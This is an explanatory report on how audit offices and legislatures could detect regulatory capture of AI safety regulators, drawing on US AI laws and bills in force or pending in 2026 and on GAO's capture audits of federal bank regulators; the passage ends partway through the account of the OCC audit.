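# Regulatory Capture in AI Safety Oversight: How Audit Offices and Legislatures Can Detect It

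## Regulatory capture, audit offices and the AI safety rules now in place

Legislatures that create AI safety regulators have reason to worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees, or another private interest, to the public's detriment. Economists and political scientists have studied capture for half a century, mostly in older industries such as banking and trucking, and only recently in AI. Three US states now have safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. A federal office tests some models before release, and a bill in Congress would create a federal regulator that could license private inspectors.

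Audit offices exist to answer this sort of question with evidence. The main one in the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audits federal agencies and programs for Congress and has examined bank regulators for capture. No audit office appears to have done the same for an AI safety regulator, so the method for doing so has to come largely from the bank cases and from research on capture.

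### What counts as capture

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), an audit of how the Federal Reserve oversees the largest US banks, defines regulatory capture by three conditions: the regulator acts in the service of private interests, the public interest suffers as a result, and the interested parties' actions caused this. An auditor can assess the first two by comparing the regulator's conduct with its legal duties. The third is a claim about cause and is much harder to prove. GAO notes that some scholars use the term only when there is both intent and action on the industry's behalf.

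GAO's auditors dealt with this by looking for "threats to supervisory independence", a category that includes capture and anything else that might compromise supervision. They chose it because they also wanted to catch regulation that drifts toward private interests for reasons unrelated to anything the industry did. That seems the right choice for a legislature too, because a regulator that goes easy on developers because it lacks staff and money can harm the public as much as one that does so because a developer pressured it. But more money would help the first regulator and do little about the second, so an audit still has to distinguish them where it can.

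The idea of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Until then, many economists had seen regulation as the public's remedy for monopoly and other market failures. Stigler analyzed it as something that firms demand and politicians supply. The state can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as granting subsidies or keeping out new competitors. A few firms with much to gain will organize to get these benefits and offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. The cost is spread across millions of people, each of whom loses too little to look into the matter, let alone fight it. The firms therefore tend to win, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

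Stigler's account mostly predicts extra regulation that shuts out rivals. Critics of bank supervision before 2008 had the opposite complaint, that supervisors were too soft. An audit of an AI regulator would have to look for both problems. Stigler's thesis also describes a tendency with large exceptions. Congress deregulated airlines in the late 1970s and trucking in 1980, over the objections of many of the firms that the old rules had protected. Nobody can infer from theory alone that a given regulator has been captured by its industry.

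People most often confuse capture with lobbying. Lobbying is a firm's attempt to influence a decision, which may fail, while capture is a condition of the regulator. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the government early access to their models. The final version cut the period for voluntary review from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The change suits the companies, but that is not enough to show capture. One would also need to know whether 30 days is long enough to test a model properly and, if not, why officials settled on it.

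Bribery is narrower than regulatory capture. It requires an official to take something of value in return for a decision, and a prosecutor has to prove that exchange against a particular person. An agency can be captured even if nobody who works there has broken the law. David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor who reviewed the New York Fed's bank supervision after the financial crisis, told Congress that it had suffered from a weak form of capture. He said supervisors deferred to the banks they oversaw and did not strictly enforce the requirements those banks had to meet.

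Reliance on industry expertise is the hardest of these to distinguish from capture, and it is unavoidable in AI because the companies have the models, the test results and many of the people who understand them. A regulator that learns from the companies is doing its job, provided it can check what they tell it and sometimes rejects it. The reliance becomes a problem when the industry's view is the only informed one that reaches the regulator, though there is no clear point at which that happens.

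### What GAO does, and how it builds a finding

GAO is part of the legislative branch. Only Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO gives first priority to audits required by a statute or by a committee report accompanying a bill, and then to requests from committee leaders. Individual members can also request audits, though GAO seldom has the staff to do them, and the Comptroller General can start work on his or her own initiative. Committee leaders include those of the minority party, so a party out of power can prompt a capture audit that the majority does not want. Two minority leaders on the House Financial Services Committee, Maxine Waters and Al Green, requested the 2017 audit of the Federal Reserve.

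Under US government auditing standards, which GAO itself writes, a full finding has four elements:

- **Criteria**: what should be happening, according to a law, a standard or the agency's own stated policy.
- **Condition**: what is in fact happening.
- **Cause**: why the two differ.
- **Effect**: the harm or risk that results from the difference.

In an audit finding, capture is a possible cause. Suppose the criterion is a statute that gives an AI regulator 30 days to review each safety incident a developer reports. Auditors pull 60 files, and the condition they find is that 20 sat for more than three months, 17 of them from the two largest developers. The effect is that two models stayed on the market with faults that a timely review would have caught. The cause could be that the largest developers file the longest reports and the office has three reviewers. It could also be that a manager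 who used to work for one of the companies told the staff to leave its files alone. Only the second explanation is capture, though the criterion, condition and effect are the same in both.

Auditors can often establish a gap and its likely effect without determining the cause. In 2017, for example, GAO reported weak safeguards against capture at the Federal Reserve and made six recommendations, but did not declare the Fed captured. The Fed neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO cannot compel an agency to act, and its work is slow. The Fed audit ran from April 2016 to November 2017, and AI developers now release several generations of models in that much time.

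Each large federal department has an inspector general, who does related work from inside the department and reports to both its head and Congress. The President can remove most of them. Inspectors general follow one organization year after year and run criminal investigations, so they are the natural choice to investigate a suspected bribe. GAO is outside the executive branch and can compare several regulators. GAO and inspectors general also use each other's work. In 2017, for example, GAO's auditors used reports by the Fed's inspector general as evidence.

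Unlike either office, a congressional committee can question officials in public, write a new law, and subpoena companies as well as agencies. It is also a political body bound by no auditing standard, and its members may have reached their conclusion before the first hearing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that House Democrats opened a probe that month into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions. Committees readily take up such suspicions about one official's motives, while GAO would more likely ask what rules the department has for conflicts of interest and whether it follows them.

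### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no federal licensing regime for frontier AI. It has binding state statutes and, so far, only nonbinding federal arrangements.

| Measure | Legal status | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State law, in force since January 2026 | California's attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | State law, takes effect January 2027 | New York's attorney general |
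| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Illinois authorities |
| Pre-release testing by CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Nobody |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary pledge | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending bill | If enacted, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. California splits the work between an emergency agency and a prosecutor and has no dedicated AI safety regulator. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and comes closer to creating one by setting up an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Because GAO's remit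 is federal, auditing that office for capture would fall to New York's state comptroller. California and Illinois also have state auditors, who answer to their legislatures.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, handles AI testing at the federal level. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate new models before public release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. CAISI can test models that companies provide, but it has no power to demand a model or block a release.

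The June executive order added a second voluntary review, but its terms are unclear. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House declined to publish the evaluation framework it had gone over with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. A coalition letter of September 9, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged the President to release it. Outsiders trying to detect capture need the framework because it would supply the criteria for judging the reviewers' work. Without it, they cannot tell whether a decision to pass a model was sound or a favour.

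The most prominent federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: controls on the models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already took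 some of the steps or had already promised to.

The accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (NDTV Profit, 2026) pointed out that it doesn't specify who picks the external auditors or what standards they apply. It originally had no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses all of these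 dates breaks no law, and no official breaches a legal duty by not acting. An audit office could record the lapse but would struggle to make it a finding against a regulator.

### The FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026. As introduced, it would cover companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, in three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over the previous 36 months, would also register, publish a safety plan and pay an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan. A very large one, with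 revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a licensed private body that judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough and reports at least every six months. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this officer, and the bill does not mention a Senate vote. The Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds, which would release companies from the rules, but the bill gives no power to lower them. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and GAO would report every year on whether the IVOs are independent of the industry.

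None of this is law. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. The bill has since been rewritten, and the main dispute is over state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published that month lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets. If the bill passed in that form, a single federal office would replace much of the binding oversight in the table above, and an industry that captured that office would face few other regulators.

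On November 19 Trahan released a revised section-by-section summary that makes the federal rules a minimum standard, so they would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. No new bill text had appeared by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the rewrite also widens incident reporting and adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

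She has little time in this Congress, which ends on January 3, 2027, when every unpassed bill expires. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on which ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers also haven't settled which agency would be the regulator. Rep. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, has a rival bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). With a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises, and developers would have a strong interest in who makes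 that decision.

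## How industry can gain control of AI safety oversight

Companies can shape a safety regulator's work long before it makes a decision, mostly by legal means. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used 17 interviews with AI policy experts to study how this happens in the United States. Their definition of capture, like GAO's, requires that industry influence caused harm to the public interest. An auditor therefore has to link a company's actions to a change in a rule or decision.

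### Seven routes from a company to a rule

Agenda-setting can begin before anyone drafts a rule. A company runs a workshop for policymakers on the main risks of AI, or publishes its own safety framework. Officials new to the subject borrow the company's list of risks when they draft a rule, and later commenters respond to that draft, so risks missing from the list tend to stay out. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that the attention on text and image generation allows police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored.

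*Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes an apparent case of capture in Washington State. In December 2018, Microsoft published a list of what a facial recognition law should contain, including independent testing and human review of important decisions. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted a legal halt to the technology, while Microsoft, which took part in the legislature's deliberations, wanted to rule out a ban. The state's 2020 law regulated government use of facial recognition but did not ban it. California's SB 53 is harder to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had the kind of risk plans it requires. The legislature may have adopted the industry's preferred rule, or it may have seen a good practice and made it binding.

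Lobbying usually starts once there is a text to change. A company's representatives meet legislative staff or agency officials, explain what a clause would cost and offer new wording, often an exemption or a higher size threshold. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues about private meetings and salon dinners as well as formal advocacy. Trade associations then repeat the request on behalf of many firms, so officials take it for the view of the whole industry even if a few large members were behind it. Interviewees also said companies had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold that defines an advanced model. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so auditors have a reason to compare companies' public and private positions.

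AI companies also control most of the technical information that a regulator needs. For example, a regulator might want to require a safety test before release. The developer knows how its models do on that test, but it might share only the favourable results or take months to answer. Without evidence that the strict rule is needed, the regulator's staff might settle in good faith for a weaker one. Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone who disagrees with them. Companies can also do the opposite and send officials more material than they can read, though only one expert mentioned this.

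A company can pay for the research that regulators will later rely on. It rarely has to tell researchers what to conclude, because it can fund work on the questions it finds useful or lend computing power that universities can't afford. The regulator's staff then find plenty of evidence on some risks and little on others, and they write the rule accordingly. Companies can also promote academics who already agree with them by endowing professorships or offering seats on advisory boards. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) points to the AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models, partly with money from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) notes that large technology companies sponsor the conference series where it was presented, so sponsorship evidently doesn't keep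 out all criticism.

Regulators and AI engineers often have the same training and know the same people. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private regulators, warns that this shared background can lead to group-think about the risks. Even if nobody asks for a favour, an official who has heard for years that only "the builders" understand AI will tend to believe a developer who calls a safeguard adequate, and to discount an outside critic. The effect is more likely to show in individual judgements than in the text of a rule. A forum post, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, argues that flexible standards leave more room for informal influence than fixed rules do, because they give officials more discretion. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about deference to the industry's technical and social status, but none suggested that regulators identify with AI companies as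 some scholars say bank regulators identified with finance.

An official who hopes to work for an AI developer in two years has a reason not to antagonize it now, and once hired can call former colleagues on its behalf. A think tank expert told Wei and colleagues that industry will eagerly seek out whoever writes the first AI rules. Another interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had become a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The extra seat does not show that Microsoft changed any rule, and the experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered when there were hardly any AI regulators for officials to leave.

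Regulated firms can also write the technical standards that determine what a law requires. Suppose a legislature requires "adequate" testing and leaves the details to a standards body. The companies can spare engineers for years of committee meetings, while a consumer group may manage to send one person. If the committee adopts the companies' draft and the regulator accepts compliance with the standard as compliance with the law, the law requires little more than the companies already do, even if the legislature meant it to be demanding. Birhane and colleagues give the example of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft. They cite critics who say that the code grew weaker at each stage, until its human rights protections were optional. Private auditors can also weaken a law's requirements in practice if they depend on developers for business.

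### How often experts and reporters see each route

Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of 17 interviews. They mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine. Deference to the industry's status and influence over the media each came up in seven. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Some also worried about lax enforcement or rules that served one public goal at the expense of another. Most did not believe that capture had already happened in US AI policy.

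These counts reflect what a small group of experts thought important, not how often each channel worked. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly for convenience and through referrals, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also showed interviewees a table of possible channels, which probably raised the counts for channels that interviewees would not have thought of themselves. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before California, New York or Illinois had passed its law. No expert suggested that companies were trying to influence the structure of regulation, such as which body would be in charge, but Congress is now debating that question.

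The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Nearly all agreed on preventing harm, but they differed on goals such as innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. So an auditor can't rely on expert consensus about the public interest, and would do better to take the goal from the statute that created the regulator.

Birhane and colleagues instead searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, which they grouped into five categories. Researchers had collected and shared 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. They counted 249 instances, with at least one in 89 of the articles. Influence on knowledge and public debate was the most common category, which fits the interviewees' emphasis on agenda-setting. Evasion of the law was second. The argument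 that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

The 249 instances do not amount to 249 cases of capture, because the list includes hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and ignoring existing laws. A company can do all of those without changing what any regulator does, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. The labels also depend on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

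Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Part of that gap must come from selection, because they chose the first set for its focus on regulation and the industry's narratives. But reporters also hear public campaigns all the time and rarely see private meetings. An audit office that relied on press coverage would probably underestimate lobbying, which interviewees singled out in 13 of 17 interviews, so it needs the agency's own records.

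### Do large developers want stricter rules or weaker ones?

Critics of the AI industry disagree about what it wants from regulators. Some say large developers support safety rules because the rules burden smaller rivals. Others say large developers weaken or prevent the rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers want barriers to entry, drawing on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Yandle's example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it closed their legal competitors for a day. In AI, the safety advocates are the Baptists. Many are sincere, and they give politicians a respectable reason to pass costly rules that established companies can afford more easily than start-ups. R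 Street thinks the incumbents have a strong motive to seek such rules because five or six companies keep overtaking one another, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that laws written for a new technology generally entrench the incumbents. A company may only need to ask the government to write its existing practices into law, which, as the former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues, costs it little and forces competitors to catch up.

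This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but R Street gives no example of an AI safety law that has shut out a competitor. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully, which is now out of date. The other said regulatory barriers are irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, which still seems right for the most advanced models. The tiered duties in the FRONTIER Act as introduced would also put most of the cost on the largest firms.

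Businesses other than AI developers might also want strict rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists law, healthcare, education and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten. Any of them might press a regulator to hold AI back, and an audit that examined only the regulator's contacts with developers would miss that pressure.

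There is more documentary evidence that companies weaken rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how the industry cooperated willingly with the federal AI safety institute, CAISI's predecessor, while large parts of it fought California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

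Yew and Judge argue that safety work can itself hold off regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn the ground ahead of a wildfire to deprive it of fuel. Developers promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The developers describe the tests as rigorous, which suggests that governments can rely on the promises, but also as immature, which suggests that it is too soon for a law. In his letter on SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of the science a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, and their involvement makes the voluntary system more credible. Yew and Judge also note that Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the final act exempts many open-source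 systems.

Companies can have good reasons for all of this, though. A test may measure one ability well and another badly, so the science can be useful but immature. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety techniques are ineffective. Voluntary promises also did not stop three states from passing binding laws, although the federal arrangements are still voluntary.

Some safety rules deserve opposition, too. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to model one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. It shows that badly designed minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the builder cuts its own safety effort and relies on what the law demands of the adapter. A developer that opposed such a rule would be helping the public. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees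 feared that industry influence would move duties from developers to the companies that deploy their models. That could produce a rule that looks strict but makes AI less safe, and an auditor who only counted the requirements would be misled.

The evidence so far suggests that weakening is the bigger risk, but an audit can test for both because each should leave different evidence. If large developers have captured a regulator to keep rivals out, auditors should find that those developers supported the costly provisions in private as well as in public. They should also find similar costs for small and large firms, exemptions for models already on the market, and longer waits for newcomers. If the capture is corrosive, auditors should find that large developers asked for higher thresholds and later deadlines, and that the agency agreed without much evidence. They should also find that serious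 incidents ended without penalties and that binding duties became guidance.

Suppose a regulator doubles the size at which a developer must hire an outside auditor. The change exempts mid-sized companies but not the largest ones, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to keep rivals out. It could be corrosive capture, or the old threshold may have been too low. If the regulator instead kept the threshold but required two years of past audits before any new release, established developers could comply at once, while a newcomer would have to wait.

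The FRONTIER Act allows its size thresholds to be raised but never lowered, which gives companies that want weaker rules more opportunity than those that want barriers to entry. But looser rules can also favour incumbents. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* criticizes proposed EU changes that would let companies process sensitive data for AI with "appropriate" safeguards. It argues that small firms would struggle to document what counts as appropriate, while dominant firms would in effect be free to proceed.

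### Whether AI is unusually exposed

According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents, who can exploit it for economic or political advantage. People who hold this view usually point out that the technology changes fast, that there are few companies, and that those companies know much more than the regulator. All of this is true of AI, but other industries have had similar problems with very different results.

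Drug companies run the trials of their own products and know more about them than any official does, but US law lets the Food and Drug Administration keep a drug off the market until the company supplies enough evidence. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more safety data on thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug never reached the general US market, while in other countries it caused thousands of birth defects. Missing information counted against the company, whereas in CAISI's voluntary testing it counts against the government.

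Legal powers don't guarantee independence either. The Minerals Management Service oversaw US offshore drilling until the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts that federal investigators found its staff had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies they regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. Hiring better engineers would not have fixed this misconduct. The government abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

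An interviewee quoted by Wei and colleagues compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because so few credible experts on AI policy are independent of the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress separated the two jobs in 1974 after long criticism of the conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act would place its regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

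AI differs most from these industries in speed. A drug trial takes years, while developers release new models every few months, so an AI regulator has to keep revising its tests and thresholds. Each revision gives companies another chance to influence the result. Dickinson adds that formal rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. These are less transparent than formal rules, and auditors may find far fewer records of who asked for what.

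Metcalf's claim is therefore plausible, but much of the exposure to capture comes from how governments have set up AI oversight, which they could change. The small number of companies may matter less than it seems, because they compete fiercely and a regulator that doubts one developer's account can ask another's engineers.

### The records each route would leave

An agency will hold many of the relevant records, but records on research funding and standards committees are often held elsewhere. Each route to industry control also has innocent explanations that an auditor would need to rule out.

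| Route | Records to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Workshop materials, company frameworks and the first internal drafts of a rule | The company had identified the most serious risks |
| Lobbying | Calendars, emails, proposed wording and successive drafts | The old wording was unworkable |
| Control of technical information | Data requests, response times, refusals and the evidence cited for a decision | The data did not exist or posed a security risk |
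| Research funding | Grant disclosures for the studies that the regulator relied on | Nobody else would pay for the work |
| Shared outlook | Staff backgrounds, lists of experts consulted and written reasons for rejecting critics | The critics were wrong |
| Job prospects | Ethics filings, recusals, job negotiations and the official's case files | The official had no say in the company's cases |
| Standards written by regulated firms | Committee membership, attendance, drafts and votes | Only the companies had the necessary engineers |

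## How GAO audited three bank regulators for capture

Between 2016 and 2020, GAO looked for records of this kind at the three federal agencies that supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). These audits are the closest working model for a capture audit of an AI regulator. Waters and Green requested all three, and GAO started them at the same time. The inquiry continued through a change of House majority. Waters's party had won control and she chaired the committee by the time the second audit came out in January 2019.

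The auditors asked roughly the same three questions each time. Does the agency have safeguards in how it supervises banks? Does it deal with its employees' conflicts of interest? Does it manage capture as a risk to the whole agency?

### The framework

For the OCC audit, GAO built a framework from economic theory about collusion. In these models the public relies on a supervisor to report truthfully on a firm, and the firm may reward the supervisor for keeping quiet. GAO started from a condition in a 1997 paper by the economist Roland Strausz under which such a deal doesn't pay. In simplified notation:

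*k* × *B* ≤ *C*

GAO read *B* as the industry's potential benefit from capturing the process, *k* as the avenues for offering inducements to officials, and *C* as a culture that values independence and public service. Suppose a lenient decision is worth $50 million to a company, and ethics rules are tight enough that only 1% of that can reach the official in any form, including future salary. The official's attachment to the job and its purpose then has to outweigh $500,000. Nobody can measure *C* in dollars, but the possible inducement grows in proportion to the value of the decision. If the decision is worth $5 billion, as the release date of a leading AI model might be, the same ethics rules leave an inducement of $50 million. An agency in that position can't depend on ethics rules alone, and also has to reduce what a company could gain by capturing any one official.

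GAO turned each term into an objective and listed controls that serve it. An agency reduces the benefit of capture by making sure that no one person can deliver a favorable decision and that a biased decision is likely to be detected. It can have people with different ties to the industry review each decision, and rotate the staff who hold key positions. It can keep a full record of important decisions, including who disagreed and how the team settled the disagreement. It can also log every contact with the industry, whether routine or unsolicited, and let junior staff appeal decisions they think are biased.

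Agencies block the avenues of inducement mainly through ethics rules. They can forbid employees to hold a financial interest in a regulated firm, check employees' holdings through annual disclosure forms, and impose cooling-off periods before employees may work for or represent certain firms. GAO warned that these controls are hard to apply and may be too narrow to protect an agency. Regulators have to meet the people they regulate, and too many restrictions shrink the pool of talent.

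The third objective, a culture of independence, calls for a clear public mission, training, especially for people from the industry, and promotion and pay that reward employees who stand by the mission. OCC's vision statement, for example, once included the goal of helping national banks compete. OCC revised the statement in 2013 after international reviewers questioned that goal. It also trains some examiners to handle confrontational bankers.

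GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), the FDIC audit, widened the framework to cover inducements other than money. Bank executives can make a confrontation so unpleasant that an examiner softens the findings to avoid another one. Law firms and consultants can offer examiners jobs on behalf of their banking clients, so a check that covers only moves from the regulator to banks would miss these offers.

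GAO used the framework to decide where to look, but it judged the agencies against the federal government's internal control standards, under which managers should respond to risks, document significant events and check that their controls work. In the FDIC audit, it also used the agency's own policies. These criteria are harder for an agency to dismiss than an economist's inequality, because the agency is supposed to follow them.

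### The Federal Reserve: no record of where examiners went

The 2017 audit covered the Fed's program for the largest and most complex financial institutions, which then numbered 13 and included JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. Regional Reserve Banks in Boston, New York, Richmond and San Francisco examine these firms, and the Board of Governors in Washington oversees the work. GAO reviewed the Fed's policies, risk documents and earlier internal reviews, and collected data on conflicts of interest and employment from 2011 to 2016. It also interviewed examiners and senior officials, individually and in focus groups.

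GAO found that the Federal Reserve Board had not finished building an enterprise risk management system, which identifies and ranks risks across an agency and tracks the response to them. The Fed's inspector general had recommended one in 2013 and the Board had agreed, but it began work only in January 2017. By August it still had no settled way to identify and assess risks, and a senior official was unsure how capture related to the project. The four Reserve Banks had their own systems, but their risk officers could not see confidential information about supervision, so their annual risk reports left out supervision, the activity that capture would distort.

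The treatment of dissent also varied. Internal reviewers could not tell from the files in New York and Richmond how far teams had considered examiners' disagreements. New York responded with a template for recording changes to findings, and Richmond began sending a scribe to the meetings. But people in New York still said in GAO's focus groups that the head of each team influenced whether examiners spoke up.

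GAO's most concrete finding was a gap in the employment data. Of 198 examiners who left the program between 2011 and July 2016, 80 went to financial firms, including 37 who joined one of the firms in the program. The Reserve Banks had no record of the next employer for another 71. The share who joined the industry could therefore have been between 40% and 76%, though some of the 71 had retired or had no job lined up. San Francisco tracked only departures to supervised firms, Boston had to compile its figures by hand, and the Board didn't systematically collect this information for its own staff.

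Under its own rules, the Fed is supposed to review an examiner's work for signs of favoritism when the examiner leaves for a firm he or she examined in the past year. It can't do that reliably without knowing where departing examiners go. GAO also found a gap in the one-year ban on working for a firm one has supervised. The ban applied to senior examiners dedicated to a single firm, but not to those who led "horizontal" examinations, which compare several firms on one issue such as cybersecurity.

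In six recommendations, GAO asked the Board to include capture in its risk system, write common guidance for the four Reserve Banks and monitor whether they followed it, streamline its conflict checks, record past and future employers, and assess its ethics program periodically. The Fed described work already under way on these points. It also said it believed it was already managing the risk effectively, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

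### The Comptroller of the Currency: the ninth draft

OCC, a Treasury bureau, supervises national banks. Its large-bank unit had about 720 examiners for 20 banks, with $10.1 trillion in assets under its supervision. GAO reviewed the workpapers of three examinations from fiscal year 2017, one each from Charlotte, New York and San Francisco. It interviewed 69 employees, including all the deputy comptrollers, who each manage a portfolio of large banks. Afterwards it invited everyone to add anonymous comments by email but received none.

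GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) lists several protections OCC already had against capture, including a formal declaration that capture was an agency-wide risk, a rule that lead examiners move to a different bank every five years, and a review of findings by other staff before OCC sends them to the bank. But OCC's files did not show how these reviews had gone.

When OCC finds a serious weakness, it can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written notice to the bank's board and senior management. Bankers have reason to avoid these notices, and some receive bonuses for a clean record. In two of the three examinations, staff had proposed notices that never reached the final letter to the bank. According to one file, the bank had started to fix the problem and another regulator planned to look at it. Either might have been a good reason to drop the notice, but the file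 contained no explanation of the decision.

The drafts might have helped, but OCC policy required teams to delete them. The auditors could tell from the file names in one examination that the final letter was the ninth draft, but the other eight no longer existed.

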